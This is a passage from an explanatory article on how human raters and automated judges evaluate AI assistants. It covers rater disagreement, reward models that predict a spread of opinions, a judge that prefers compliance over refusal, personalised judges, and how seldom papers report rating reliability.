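| Most raters declared a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters had strong opposite preferences | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Labeling one reply as better is reasonable if a company wants the majority's choice and three of four raters prefer that reply. It is harder to defend when raters are evenly split, and an assistant trained on such labels will learn to follow one side's preferences.

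To represent disagreement, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of opinions. One version predicts an average reward and a spread for each reply, and another predicts how many people would give each score from 1 to 5. The researchers tested whether models could tell a random pair of replies that people disagreed about from a random pair they agreed about. Ordinary reward models picked the disputed pair 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The new models picked it 58% to 65% of the time, so they still miss many disputes. The version with a spread predicted which reply people preferred as well as ordinary models did.

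On disputed pairs, the judge also favoured particular policies. When one assistant complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. Zhang and colleagues then used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that relies on an automated judge. On 21 of them, some assistants complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. Assistants that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request lost in five cases out of six.

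The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general tests. This would stop the judge from penalising a cautious assistant, but the test would no longer cover the requests where a policy matters most. A company could instead put these prompts in a separate test and score the responses against the policy it has chosen.

### Checking a judge when several answers are acceptable

Forced choice makes this problem worse, because a rater who finds two answers reasonable can report only one. Guerdan and colleagues therefore propose asking at least some raters for every answer they find acceptable. For each item, researchers would calculate the share of people who accept each answer and compare those shares with the judge's. They would also check whether the judge's ratings lead to the same decisions as people's ratings, such as blocking a comment when at least half of people accept the label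 "toxic".

A case study compared five judges on comments that people had already rated. One answer option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", and some people who chose it might also have accepted "toxic". The data don't show how many, so the study tried several values for that number. The table shows how often the chosen judge led to the same decision as people's ratings.

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge that best matches the majority | Judge that best matches the shares | Best of the five judges |
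|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% | 61% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% | 66% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% | 68% |
| 30% | 55% | 79% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 96% | 100% |

At 30%, the usual method picked a judge that was about a third worse than the best one (55% against 84%). But comparing shares was far worse when few people would also have accepted "toxic". A low average error across all the shares doesn't guarantee good decisions at the 50% line. The most direct method is to choose the judge that best makes the decision it is needed for, but that still requires knowing which answers people accept. Asking a small sample of raters for all acceptable answers would replace the assumption with an estimate.

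More ratings per item also help. In the researchers' simulations, going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than a better agreement measure did. With one rating per item, decisions to allow or block differed from those of the whole population on 30% of items. Letting raters answer "both acceptable" made one rating about as useful as three forced choices.

### Alternatives to one true score

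The simplest alternative is to keep the full distribution of ratings, so that developers can see which replies divide people. This requires many raters for each reply. The main objection is that a wide distribution doesn't show why raters disagreed. The spread can reflect taste, strictness or carelessness, and a model that reproduces it faithfully will also reproduce the carelessness.

Reporting results by group can reveal problems that an overall figure hides. If a judge matches 90% of ratings from four-fifths of users and 60% from the rest, its overall agreement is still 84%. Caban cites a study of toxicity judgements in 60 language varieties, which found that models agreed with people systematically more on some dialects than on others. To detect such gaps, researchers need enough raters from every group, and small groups are the hardest to recruit. But a group average can itself be treated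 as a "true score", even though people of the same background often disagree.

A more ambitious alternative is to predict how each user will rate a reply. Wang and colleagues built a judge that does this for PersTurnBench, a benchmark from May 2026. The judge first reads a user's past ratings and summarises what separated a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5 for that person. It then scores a new reply and adjusts the score for how that user tends to rate. The past ratings came from other kinds of task, so the judge might predict a user's rating of travel advice from their ratings of recipes and gift ideas.

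The judge given this history had a correlation of 0.36 with users' scores, higher than judges without it, but this explains only 13% of the variance. Users' inconsistency limits how high the correlation could go, but the study doesn't measure that inconsistency. The judge was also the best of those tested at detecting dissatisfaction, with an F1 score of 0.37 out of a possible 1. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

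In PersTurnBench, this judge scores new assistants' replies at 300 points in old conversations. The method requires a history of ratings from each user, which raises privacy concerns and excludes new users. It also can't show how the user would have responded to the new reply. Most of the users were Chinese students doing planning tasks. Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark as a way to screen assistants, not as a replacement for human evaluation. Even a perfect prediction would only reproduce the user's opinion, including any satisfaction with a wrong answer.

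Task outcomes, such as whether a student got a maths answer right, don't depend on what the user thought of the assistant. But outcomes that take weeks to appear are expensive to measure, and many tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, have no clear outcome. Outcomes also don't measure how much effort the user had to make or how the assistant treated them.

Automatic checks of outcomes can also be unreliable. Caban cites a review of agent benchmarks in which a program that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. In another study Caban describes, a check that searched for certain text in the output agreed with each of two people barely better than chance (kappa 0.05), although the two people agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.84). Researchers therefore need human judgement to check the outcome measure too, though people usually agree more easily on whether a ticket was booked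 than on whether the service was good.

### How often studies report reliability

Readers can judge whether human ratings are a sound standard only if researchers report how reliable the ratings are, and many don't. In August 2026, Caban reviewed 55 papers related to evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

| What the paper reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| No chance-corrected agreement and no percent agreement | 26 |
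| A coefficient that didn't suit the design | 11 |
| Percent agreement only | 5 |
| A suitable coefficient without a stated threshold or reason | 2 |
| A suitable coefficient with a threshold and reason | 11 |

These shares don't estimate how common the problem is in the field, because Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure. Five of the 55 papers had no ratings of their own, so they had no rating reliability to report, and several others relied on fixed automatic checks.

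The review also tested its own reliability by having three language models classify the same papers. Agreement among Caban and the models was high on which coefficient a paper had reported (alpha 0.83) but much lower on whether that coefficient suited the design (0.54). Their estimates of the share of papers with missing or inadequate statistics ranged from 61% to 84%, so the count of 26 is more dependable than Caban's overall figure of 80%.

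Some of Caban's criteria are strict. One rules out averaging Cohen's kappa over changing pairs of raters, which would probably count against UPHELD's 0.33. Such an average still gives readers a useful idea of how much people disagreed.

Leaving out reliability altogether does more harm. Caban gives the example of a judge that matches people's labels 68% of the time. If people approved of 68% of the replies, a program that approved everything would do just as well. Readers also can't tell whether 68% is close to the best any judge could achieve unless they know how often the raters agree with each other.
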